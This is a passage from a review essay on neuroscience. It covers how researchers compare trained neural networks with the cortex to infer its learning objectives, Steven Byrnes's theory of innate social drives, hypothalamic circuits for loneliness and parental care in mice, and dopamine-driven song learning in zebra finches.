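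Hsu and colleagues report that in anaesthetised rats, a painful pinch or shock inhibits dopamine neurons in the upper part of the ventral tegmental area and excites those in the lower part. Averaging over both groups could make it look as if the event hardly mattered to the animal.

Nearly all of these experiments used mice or rats and simple rewards. Brain scans of people have shown signals that resemble prediction errors, and Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the nucleus accumbens rises when people expect relief from pain. But scans cannot track individual dopamine neurons, and Mineault and colleagues point out that most human studies use gambling and similar tasks, which are poorly suited to finding innate rewards. Hunger, thirst and the need for salt are also unusually easy to study, because an experimenter can create the need, relieve it and measure the result in the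 animal's blood.

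## Comparing neural networks with the cortex to infer its training objectives

Researchers try to infer the cortex's training objectives from what it has learned, because they can't adjust those objectives directly the way they can make a rat hungry. They train artificial neural networks on different objectives and find which objective produces internal activity that best matches neural recordings. Neuroscientists call these networks task-driven.

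### How researchers score a network

Suppose a monkey looks at photographs while electrodes record from its inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Researchers show a trained network the same photographs and note the activity x₁, x₂ and so on of the units in one of its layers. They then predict the response at each electrode as a weighted sum:

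ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Researchers choose the weights that best predict responses to most of the photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the rest. Only the weights depend on brain data. If the score is high, the task may have led the network to learn features like the brain's.

Brain-Score, a public benchmark from 2018, ranks networks this way. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes its test for IT, which uses 2,560 images and 168 electrodes. Brain-Score fits the regression on 90% of the images, predicts the neural responses to the other 10%, repeats this ten times, and divides the result by the highest possible score. A separate test checks whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do.

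An alternative method, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. It tests whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain.

### Recognising objects with and without labels

The method's first big success came from object recognition. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong et al., 2014) found that the better a network categorised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared IT with 28 models without strong supervision and with seven layers of a network trained on labelled images. Models that better separated animate from inanimate things tended to be more similar to IT,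 with a correlation of 0.75 in humans and 0.68 in monkeys. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte pointed out that this might only reflect IT's grouping of objects by category.

Monkeys, however, don't grow up with millions of labelled photographs, and self-supervised networks learn without labels. In the contrastive version, a network learns to respond similarly to two altered copies of one photograph and differently to different photographs. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, found that the best networks of this kind matched the monkey visual system about as well as supervised ones, both in IT and in the earlier areas V1 and V4. Networks that learned to reconstruct an image or predict the next video frame matched it less well. The method can therefore reject some objectives, but these results didn't distinguish between the two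 that fit well, recognising labelled objects and telling individual images apart.

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) ran over 1.8 billion regressions on 224 models. With other factors held constant, networks that learned from images alone predicted brain responses almost as well as networks that learned to match images with text, which makes it harder to infer the brain's training objective from such comparisons. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

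### Predicting the next word

Language models seem to offer a clearer case. Models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain responses to sentences. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the strongest explain close to 100% of the variation in these responses that any model could explain. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) took such findings to suggest that predicting words is enough to make a network converge on brain-like computations.

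Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested whether the match is really evidence of prediction. Five people each listened to about five hours of English podcasts in a scanner. The researchers measured how well 97 sets of features from various language systems predicted the listeners' brain activity. Sets that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.847, which confirmed the earlier results.

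They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the internal features of a program that translates English into German. This also correlated with the fit to the brain, at 0.780, nearly as strongly as next-word prediction did. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so their brains presumably didn't learn by translating into it, and the correlation for next-word prediction doesn't show that the brain learns by predicting words either. A score for how well each set reconstructed all the others had a correlation of 0.864 with the fit to the brain. Antonello and Huth conclude that language models fit the brain because they capture many kinds of linguistic information, which are useful for prediction, translation and much else.

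Mineault and colleagues cite this result as showing that next-word prediction and German-to-English translation predict brain responses equally well. The translation was actually from English to German, and the experiment compared correlations across many sets of features rather than testing two objectives against each other. Even so, the result undermines the inference, because it shows that a strong correlation with an objective is poor evidence that the brain has that objective.

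Antonello and Huth also compared the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth fits the brain better, and adding the last layer to the ninth does not improve the fit. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) likewise found that the richness of a layer's features explains its fit to the brain better than its ability to predict the next word does.

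These results count against the idea that the scanned brain areas represent the next word as GPT-2's last layer does. They are weaker evidence about what trained those areas, because training on next-word prediction also produced GPT-2's ninth layer. Antonello and Huth accept that prediction might still be a training objective, but object that supporters of this view haven't said what observation would prove them wrong.

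Some researchers thought they had more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words, because a word's features can predict brain activity from before the listener hears it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues, who found the same effect in a representation of the current sound, which makes no predictions. Neighbouring words depend on each other (after "Statue of", "Liberty" is likely), so information about the present word is also information about the next.

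### Why different objectives fit equally well

Part of the trouble is that a weighted sum can predict a neuron equally well from networks with different units. Suppose one network has a unit for an object's size, s, and a unit for whether it is alive, a. Another network has units for s + a and s − a. A neuron that responds only to living things matches a in the first network and half the difference between the two units in the second, so both networks predict it perfectly. A network with a thousand extra features that the brain area lacks could also get a perfect score, because the regression can give those features a weight of zero.

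The regression also has many weights to fit. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used 5,919 features per layer and learned the weights from 1,000 video clips. Its regression discouraged large weights, a standard way to handle having more features than clips, but the scores then depend partly on how the features are scaled and distributed. Mineault and colleagues note that seemingly harmless changes to the scoring can change how the models rank.

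Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data share a set of features, and that these shared features best match the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Features specific to a training objective therefore contribute little to the match.

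A network can fit the cortex well without being trained on a perceptual task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks that were trained only to predict brain scans, yet rival the best task-driven ones. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some networks matched the monkey visual system fairly well before any training, because of their architecture.

Some reward functions cannot be distinguished from behaviour even in principle, but better neural measurements might help distinguish the cortex's training objectives. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives conditions under which every optimal solution to certain objectives contains the same set of single-neuron responses. When these conditions hold, the responses of individual neurons carry information that a weighted sum discards, such as whether a unit encodes a or s + a. A researcher would still have to show that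 rival objectives predict different responses.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues found that visual Brain-Score results on nine datasets stayed flat for about six years, while other machine-learning benchmarks went from difficult to solved. Engineers had built most of the scored networks for other purposes, so the plateau shows that progress in engineering wasn't making networks more like the visual cortex. It doesn't show whether a less common training objective would.

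Gokce and Schrimpf investigated the plateau by training over 600 networks under controlled conditions. With C as the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the neural score followed the curve

S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Under this formula, a hundredfold increase in computation from 10¹⁹ operations raises the score only from 0.42 to 0.45, and no amount of computation raises it above 0.48. Under the corresponding formula for behaviour, 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06), the score rises from 0.39 to 0.54 for the same increase and has no ceiling below a perfect score. A network can therefore come to make the same mistakes as a primate without its internal activity becoming much more like the primate's. All these networks learned to classify images, so the 0.48 ceiling could reflect that objective, the architectures or the data.

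A more recent candidate is V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the missing parts of videos. Höfling and colleagues compared it with 46 other models, using brain scans of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second clips. The V-JEPA 2 models had the highest overall scores, but several other models did about equally well in most brain areas. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a model that learns the three-dimensional layout of a scene were among the best. Using weighted sums, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, so the test could do little to distinguish them.

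The researchers therefore devised a stricter test. One person's V1 predicts some areas of another person's visual cortex better than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model layer that resembled V1 should reproduce it. Models with equal scores had very different patterns, and no model's pattern matched people's patterns as closely as those matched each other. The test ruled out the V-JEPA models for most areas.

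This is real progress in ruling out models, but it doesn't isolate the objective, because the leading models also differ in architecture and training data. The 47 models included 26 networks that shared an architecture and a training set of four million indoor scenes but were each trained on a different task. These would have allowed a cleaner comparison of objectives, but they all fitted the brain worse than the rest. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used networks trained on diverse tasks and found that V4 tends to specialize in tasks about what things are. In mice, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that shallow networks with contrastive objectives fitted best. At most, these studies narrow the options to a broad family of objectives.

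### Experiments that could separate the candidates

One remedy is to choose stimuli for which the candidates make different predictions. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared learning methods within a single architecture. On natural images, no unsupervised method predicted neural responses significantly better than supervised learning. On synthetic images, one contrastive method was substantially better. Unusual images can therefore reveal differences between methods that ordinary photographs do not, but which method performs best then depends on which images the experimenter considers a fair test.

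Researchers can also make the fit less flexible. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) allowed each prediction to use only a few features. In the example of size and life, a limit of one feature would favour the network with a separate unit for living things. The restriction helped distinguish the effects of training from those of architecture.

In a closed-loop experiment, researchers use a fitted model to select the next stimulus. They search for an image or sentence that the model predicts will produce unusually high or low activity, then present it and check whether it does. In a September 2025 talk, Schrimpf cited experiments that used language models in this way to control activity in the human language system. This is a harder test than predicting responses to stimuli chosen independently of the model. But it tests the fitted model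 as a whole, and sentences selected using a model with a different objective might work equally well. To compare objectives, researchers would need stimuli for which one model predicts high activity and the other predicts low activity.

Mineault and colleagues also point to fruit flies, whose whole brain researchers have mapped down to the connections between neurons. Recent studies trace the stages of processing that lead to particular fly behaviours by combining this kind of map with task-driven networks and experiments that intervene in the brain. A known wiring diagram fixes much of the network's architecture, and an intervention can show whether a cell does what the model requires. No whole-brain map exists for mammals, and researchers haven't yet inferred a mammalian loss function this way, but the roadmap presents the fly studies as an indication of how they might.

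### From perception to motivation

A perceptual objective determines what the cortex learns to tell apart, but a reward determines which of those things the animal seeks or avoids. An owl and a vole both need to recognise voles, the owl to eat them and the vole to find a mate.

Perceptual objectives may still offer hints about what has mattered to a species. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared a neural network biased towards animals with brain scans of 16 people. In the front part of a high-level visual region, the network's similarity pattern had a correlation of 0.18 with the brain's, against 0.11 for a network biased towards objects and 0.08 for a standard one. The correlations are small, but they suggest that the region gives animals more weight than ordinary object recognition would. This could be because animals mattered as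 predators, prey or companions, and the scans can't distinguish between these explanations.

Perception also supplies the concepts that values are about. Someone who could not recognise distress in a face would find it hard to care about that distress. An AI system with human-like perceptual features might therefore understand more reliably what people mean by "distress", but those features would not give it the goal of relieving distress.

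To study motivation with the same method, researchers would have to train agents on different rewards and compare the agents with brain areas whose activity depends on what the animal needs. Mineault and colleagues report that areas outside the sensory and motor systems are still difficult to model, partly because there are no good artificial models of some of the relevant tasks.

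## Innate social drives

Some researchers instead ask how a genome could build a desire for company or approval, and others search the hypothalamus of mice for the neurons responsible for social drives. Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems Marblestone adopts, has a detailed theory of how the genome might build such drives. He wants an explanation as explicit as a computer program, one that lists what triggers each drive and which neurons implement it.

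### Learning and steering

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes sorts brain areas by whether they learn from scratch. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He claims its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. Some act directly, for instance by producing goosebumps in the cold, while others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

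Byrnes argues for the division mainly by pointing out that mammals process what they see twice, in the visual cortex and in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. He thinks this duplication is necessary, though one popular book on the brain treats it as clumsy design. For a mouse, a dark shape that expands overhead often means a bird of prey, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes them run away. The genome could not have connected the escape response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns, and nothing determines in advance which of its neurons will represent an expanding dark shape. An innate detector therefore has to be outside the part that learns. Fruit flies similarly process smells in both a learning area and a separate one.

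The concentration of cell types below the cortex, which Marblestone cites, is also consistent with this division.

Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems and that the learning subsystem later grew. Critics might object that the two-subsystem model revives the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, but Byrnes also rejects that theory. The telencephalon, which overlaps with much of the learning subsystem, takes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but they don't show that the telencephalon starts out blank.

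### The grounding problem

Suppose Ana hears that Zoe admires her, and the news gives her a rush of pleasure. If the pleasure comes from an innate drive, a circuit in Ana's hypothalamus or brainstem must have responded to the news. But Ana had to learn who Zoe is and what admiration is. These concepts are unlabeled patterns of activity in her cortex, and different neurons would represent them in another person's cortex. How could a circuit that her genome built long before she met Zoe respond to the right pattern? Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

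The brain can detect a need for water directly, because some neurons sense the composition of the blood. It has no such sensor for admiration. Detecting a smiling face would not be enough, since the person may be smiling at someone else.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that generalisation alone would not keep Zoe's pleasure seeming good to Ana. Zoe's pleasure resembles Ana's own, but if no reward followed when Zoe was pleased, Ana's brain would soon learn to tell the two cases apart. He makes the same point with spiders. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, a person could feel better by closing their eyes. The brain needs a way for resemblance to affect the reward itself, so that the thought of an unseen spider is punishing too.

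### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and a third version of the preprint appeared in May 2026. The theory starts with crude innate detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices, ways of walking and other signs of a person. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species).

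Small groups of neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, then extend the signal to cases where nobody is present. They learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from what the cortex is representing. After Ana has seen a few spiders, one of these predictors also responds to the word "spider" and can set off the fear reaction. Similarly, the signal for another person can turn on when Ana thinks about Zoe.

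A predictor that learned all the time would learn false associations. If a spider appeared while Ana was daydreaming about a holiday, she could become afraid of holidays. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces her attention onto the spider and lets the predictor learn only while she is attending to what she sees. This would give the genome some control over what the predictor learns, even though the genome cannot specify the concepts involved.

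In his theory, empathy comes from a predictor that learns to predict Ana's actual pleasure from her cortex's representation of feeling pleased. It learns only while she is attending to her own body. When Zoe appears, the signal for another person turns Ana's attention away from her body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her representation of feelings no longer has to match her own state, and it settles on whatever fits the person she is looking at. If Zoe looks delighted, the pattern for delight becomes active, and the predictor responds as it would to Ana's own delight. The mismatch with Ana's real state doesn't correct the predictor, because it isn't learning at that moment.

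The steering subsystem then has two signals that need no labels. One indicates that Ana is thinking about a person, and the other indicates pleasure. When both are on, that person seems pleased.

Two further quantities turn this into a reward. A friend-or-enemy parameter sets its sign, and Ana's arousal (a momentary jump in alertness, which tracks how much is at stake) sets its size. One can write the circuit roughly as

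r = a × f × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is the arousal. If a friend looks upset, with p = −2, f = 1 and a = 1, Ana receives a reward of −2. If her boss is equally upset and the stakes feel three times as high, the reward is −6. A rival's distress, with f = −1 and a = 1, gives her a reward of 2.

The formula doesn't refer to admiration or to Ana. Byrnes's explanation is that the circuit fires most strongly when someone meets her eye, turns towards her or calls to her. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about her, so the pleasure the circuit detects is usually about her. She gradually comes to want people to be pleased with her. Later, the predictors can produce some of the same reward when she only hears that Zoe admires her.

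A testable consequence of this answer to the grounding problem is that innate social drives should respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or believe.

### Four rewards from one circuit

Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
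|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness is rewarding and their suffering is punishing | Approval reward: their good opinion is rewarding and their disapproval is punishing |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering is rewarding and their happiness is punishing | Provocation reward: their displeasure with you is rewarding |

Sympathy reward is meant to explain why people help their friends. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether anyone helps purely for another person's sake. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, defends the hypothesis that concern for someone in need motivates people to help with that person's welfare as their ultimate goal, against the older view that the ultimate goal is always to benefit oneself. Byrnes's theory fits part of each view, since the reward arises in the helper's own brain but the helper learns to want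 the friend's welfare as an end in itself.

The same reward can also teach people to look away. A person can escape the punishment by not thinking about the sufferer, or by coming to see them as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person, or better off than they are. Byrnes uses this to explain compassion fatigue and dehumanisation. He thinks people look away less often than they might partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they appear. Sympathy can also misfire by extending to teddy bears. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that someone who treats bees as automatons may begin to care about them once their friends do, so the innate detectors alone don't determine who receives sympathy.

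Approval reward has more varied effects. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, pursue prestige and follow norms. He suggests that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because the older teenagers' opinion matters more to them. He describes pride as approval reward that people give themselves by imagining how they look to others, and guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. This could explain why people often follow norms when nobody is watching. Approval reward can also conflict with sympathy. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but imagining the friend's disapproval discourages it.

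He says much less about the rewards that involve enemies. Schadenfreude reward is meant to explain spite and pleasure at a rival's misfortune, and provocation reward is meant to explain why people pick fights.

The formula also suggests how people might differ. If someone's arousal is always low, all four rewards should be weak, while hunger, which arousal doesn't multiply, should be normal. Byrnes thinks this is the root of sociopathy. He suggests, in a discussion headed *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, that evolution maintains a mixture of personalities and that an occasional child ends up with a harmful extreme. He also predicts that people with mildly low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, because direct eye contact still affects them but a stranger's voice in the distance doesn't. He hasn't checked this prediction,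 although personality questionnaires and measurements of pupil size could test it fairly cheaply.

### Loneliness in mice

The best experimental evidence for an innate social drive concerns loneliness, which Byrnes attributes to a different circuit from the one behind his four rewards. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) isolated adult female mice for up to five days from the siblings they lived with, then measured how much the mice interacted during a ten-minute reunion. In all six strains tested, isolated mice interacted more than usual. The effect grew with the length of isolation but levelled off after five days, and an hour together was enough to remove it. Isolated mice didn't become more interested in objects or more anxious, so the effect seems specific to company.

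The researchers then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and fell quiet when a companion arrived. Another group did the opposite. Food, pups, unfamiliar females and suspension by the tail did not produce the same responses.

When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber where these neurons were activated. Silencing the isolation neurons reduced how much the mice interacted after isolation. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced this interaction, and the mice preferred the chamber where those neurons were activated. Each of these experiments used six to ten mice. Silencing the reunion neurons had no clear effect, perhaps because the method missed some of them or because other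 signals also make a mouse feel that it has had enough company.

Like hunger, the arrangement has an unpleasant signal of need and a rewarding signal when the need is met. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also rose at reunion, although the researchers measured this in only three mice of the more sensitive strain. Keramati and Gutkin had been wary of applying drive reduction to social rewards because these seemed to have no regulatory system of their own. That reason now looks weaker for mice. Social need still differs from hunger in that a lack of company does not kill a mouse, as the neuroscientist Yuki Oka points out in The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*. The setpoint, if there is one, can't be the level of something the body needs to survive from day to day.

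The hypothalamus appears to monitor mainly touch. Mice that spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their siblings, were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Touching soft cloth partly satisfied the need. Isolated mice interacted less at reunion after 30 trips through a cloth-lined tunnel, but not after 30 trips through a bare one. Touching the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons in the recordings and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons.

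A cloth tunnel provides the touch that normally comes with company, roughly as saccharin provides the sweetness that normally comes with food. The innate part of the drive depends on a crude cue like this. Byrnes's theory starts from such cues, so the result supports that part of it. But a second strain, which was less sensitive to isolation, showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

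Byrnes had guessed that the signal for "thinking of a conspecific" might lie in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. The reunion neurons are in that region, but they are doubtful candidates. His signal should respond to any sign of another animal, and the mice were still lonely when they could hear and smell others behind the divider. A better test would be to record the reunion neurons while a familiar cue signaled a companion's return. If they responded to the cue alone, their behavior would be closer to what his theory requires.

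It is also unclear how widely the results apply. Liu and colleagues used only females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of isolation on hypothalamic neurons and social behaviour depended on the animals' sex and the context.

### Care, help and defeat

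Parental care seems to rely on different neurons nearby. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported that destroying neurons containing the peptide galanin in the medial preoptic area impaired parental behaviour in mice. Activating these neurons made virgin males, which often attack pups, groom the pups instead. In 2018, Dulac's laboratory found that activating the branch of these neurons that reaches the ventral tegmental area made mice more willing to cross a barrier to get to pups, which looks more like motivation than a fixed routine that needs no reward. Since pups did not activate the isolation and reunion neurons, mice probably have at least two social drives, one for company and one for the care of young.

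Experiments on helping bear more directly on sympathy. Byrnes cites a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and a 2014 study in which rats released a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. He concedes that both results could occur without his circuit, because rats may squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats may find the squeak rewarding without representing anyone's feelings. He found no clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

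The friend-or-enemy parameter has a possible counterpart in mice that lose a fight. According to The Scientist's *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance*, a team led by Dayu Lin found that after a single defeat, the hormone oxytocin helps change a circuit in the hypothalamus, and the loser then avoids the winner. So the hypothalamus can help an animal treat one individual differently after one bad experience. But for the parameter to work as Byrnes describes, the loser would also have to find the winner's distress rewarding, which is a much stronger claim than that it avoids the winner.

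### What no experiment has tested

The parts of the theory that solve the grounding problem are the least tested. Byrnes can only guess where the signal for another person is, and he says the friend and enemy neurons are "not yet known to science". No experiment has shown that seeing another person briefly turns attention away from one's own body, or that one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval. He admits evolution could just as well have produced several circuits. He considers the innate detectors and the predictors close to certain, is fairly optimistic about his account of how people read each other's feelings, and calls his account of the particular social drives speculative and oversimplified.

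He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and then examining each cell group it connects to. A complete map of the connections in a mouse brain, which he expects within years, would make this easier. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that some neurons should respond both to an animal's own pleasure and to a companion's, but adjust their connections only in response to the animal's own. If these neurons kept learning in the companion's presence, the theory could no longer explain why empathy doesn't fade.

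For now, most of the support for the theory comes from everyday experience, which Byrnes also used to build it. He once held that people want admiration mainly from those they admire, and now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important. In June 2026, he added a note to the top of his earlier essay *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* advising readers to skip most of it. Such revisions are healthy, but because he adjusts the theory to fit everyday experience, its fit with that experience is weak evidence for it.

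### How blank is the cortex?

If the cortex had more innate structure than Byrnes allows, the grounding problem would be easier and his solution less necessary. By one count, the cortex has about 180 regions, each with its own pattern of connections, and the areas that respond to faces develop in roughly the same place in most people. The genome could perhaps connect the hypothalamus directly to such an area.

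Byrnes replies that the location of a pattern in the cortex can indicate whether it represents a sound or a sight, but doesn't provide the information a social drive needs. Learning that one acquaintance finds you attractive would involve the same regions of cortex as learning that another does, yet the two might produce opposite feelings. This is a good answer to the suggestion that regions are enough, but it works less well against finer innate structure. For example, a built-in template in the cortex for a friendly gaze could do part of what he assigns to the brainstem.

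### Could people learn their social motives?

Social motives might instead be learned rewards. Infants get milk, warmth and comfort from people who smile at them, so smiles could become rewarding the way money does. Harry Harlow's experiments count against the simplest version of this idea, because infant monkeys became attached to a soft cloth "mother" and not to a wire one, even when only the wire one supplied milk. But Harlow's result concerns touch, so the wish for approval could still be learned.

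Culture determines much of what people approve of. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed on norms by acting as reinforcement and punishment. For this to work, people must already find approval rewarding. An innate drive would explain that, but so would a reward that every infant learns. Byrnes tends to attribute differences between adults of the same culture to the strength of their innate drives, because many personality traits are heritable. Heritability is weak evidence on whether the drive for approval is innate, since genes could equally affect how readily people learn a social motive.

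A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval reward might keep people punishing those who break norms, once everyone knows that punishers win approval, but it doesn't explain how the punishing began. Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters who want different dinners. One spoils the other's evening by arguing for sushi, so the other comes to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. From many such scenes, people learn that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person is doing. Someone who wants an honest friend's approval can then earn it by getting angry at liars. The reader found this plausible, but it depends on a rule for how people come to treat a friend as an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

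### Why distress can cause pity or pleasure

The same rule matters for explaining why one person's distress causes pity and another's causes pleasure, the hardest question about sympathy. Byrnes explains the difference with a friend-or-enemy parameter that changes the sign of the reward. He suggests that someone becomes more of a friend when good things happen around them, such as when they provide food, but he leaves most of the parameter's calculation to other instincts that he doesn't describe.

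Readers of *Social drives 1* offered cases that a single parameter handles badly. People can envy a close friend's success more than a stranger's, admire a rival's courage, and feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier they still want to defeat. Byrnes's answer to a similar question about "frenemies" would cover some of these cases. He proposes that separate groups of neurons represent friend and enemy and inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. A person's feelings could then switch quickly as their attention moves, such as from the soldier's uniform to his wound.

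This may be right, but it makes the theory very flexible. If pity always means that the friend neurons were active and pleasure always means that the enemy neurons were, no reaction to another person's distress could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to identify the two groups of neurons another way, such as by their activity during grooming and fighting, and then see whether their activity predicts how an animal responds when a companion is in pain.

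## How innate drives give rise to learned values

Nobody is born caring about money, string quartets or fair trials. If human values come from innate drives, some process must produce these concerns from hunger, pain and the wish for company.

### Reward that spreads to its predictors

In the simplest proposal, things become valuable by predicting a reward. Suppose a hungry child repeatedly swaps coins for buns, each of which gives a reward of 8. The value of a coin starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 8 after each swap, to 4, then 6, then 7. The child then runs an errand for a neighbour and unexpectedly gets a coin. Even without a bun, the coin's learned value produces a prediction error of 7, and the value of running errands rises from 0 to 3.5. The coin has reinforced the errand much as a bun would have, although the reward function still assigns 0 to coins.

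In this way, a few drives can give value to many things. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the genome does not have to make every useful flavour rewarding. When an animal lacks a nutrient, eating a food that contains it improves the animal's state some time later, and the animal can learn to associate the food with the improvement. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, add that illness after a meal makes the animal avoid the food. Learned values can also influence behaviour when the original need is absent. *Neural mechanisms linking Western diet consumption and cognitive impairment* reports that food cues can make rats and people eat when they are already full.

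If the baker stops taking coins, the same rule lowers the coin's value from 7 to 3.5, then 1.75, and the errands lose their appeal too. Adults usually adjust faster. Someone who reads that the bank has withdrawn a note loses interest in it before trying to spend it, because they know what money is for.

Honesty could acquire value in the same way, since honest children earn trust and praise. But then people should gradually give up honesty wherever it brings them nothing. Some do, but others return a stranger's wallet even when nobody would know if they kept it. Their habit of honesty may fade slowly, or they may imagine other people's approval, as Byrnes's approval reward implies. A learned standard might also become a source of reward itself, so that meeting it is reinforcing even if nothing else follows. The best evidence for this comes from songbirds.

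### A song to match

A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises on his own until he can sing something close to it. He isn't rewarded with food for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that such a learner must construct an internal reward function that represents what a good performance sounds like.

Memorising the song and practising it seem to depend on partly different connections. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes an experiment in which researchers cut one of the inputs to HVC, an area that helps produce song. The cut disrupted learning if they made it before the bird had learned from its tutor, but not afterwards.

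In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches. These neurons project to Area X, a region involved in learning song. While a bird sang, the researchers sometimes played a sound over one syllable so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. According to *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms*, the neurons became less active when the bird heard a distorted syllable and more active when it heard an undistorted one.

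The response to the undistorted syllable is more informative. Suppose an undistorted syllable has a reward of 1, a distorted one has a reward of 0, and half the syllables are distorted. The bird should then expect 0.5, so an undistorted syllable gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one gives −0.5. A practised finch sings that syllable correctly all day, so a correct one would not be a pleasant surprise without the distortions. The neurons therefore seem to compare how the syllable sounded with how the bird expected it to sound, just as they would compare a drop of water with the reward the bird expected.

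Alison Duffy and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine neurons also track natural variation in how well a bird sings, which suggests that they were not just reacting to the unpleasantness of the distorted sounds. The neurons probably receive this evaluation from elsewhere. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) studied a pathway to the dopamine regions from a part of the bird's brain that resembles the cortex. Mineault and colleagues conclude that cortical areas involved in learning the tutor's song compute how good each note is, and that this evaluation then reaches much older circuits for reinforcement learning.

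Adult birds still need the dopamine signal to maintain their song. In the preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found brief rises in dopamine as birds began a sequence of song. During learning, these rises had moved from later in the sequence towards its start, much as a mouse's dopamine response moves from the water to the tone. When the researchers suppressed dopamine signalling at the start of sequences, the adults' song gradually deteriorated. But dopamine probably does more than signal how well a bird sang. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* suggests that in Bengalese finches it may also affect how much effort a bird makes and which correction it chooses.

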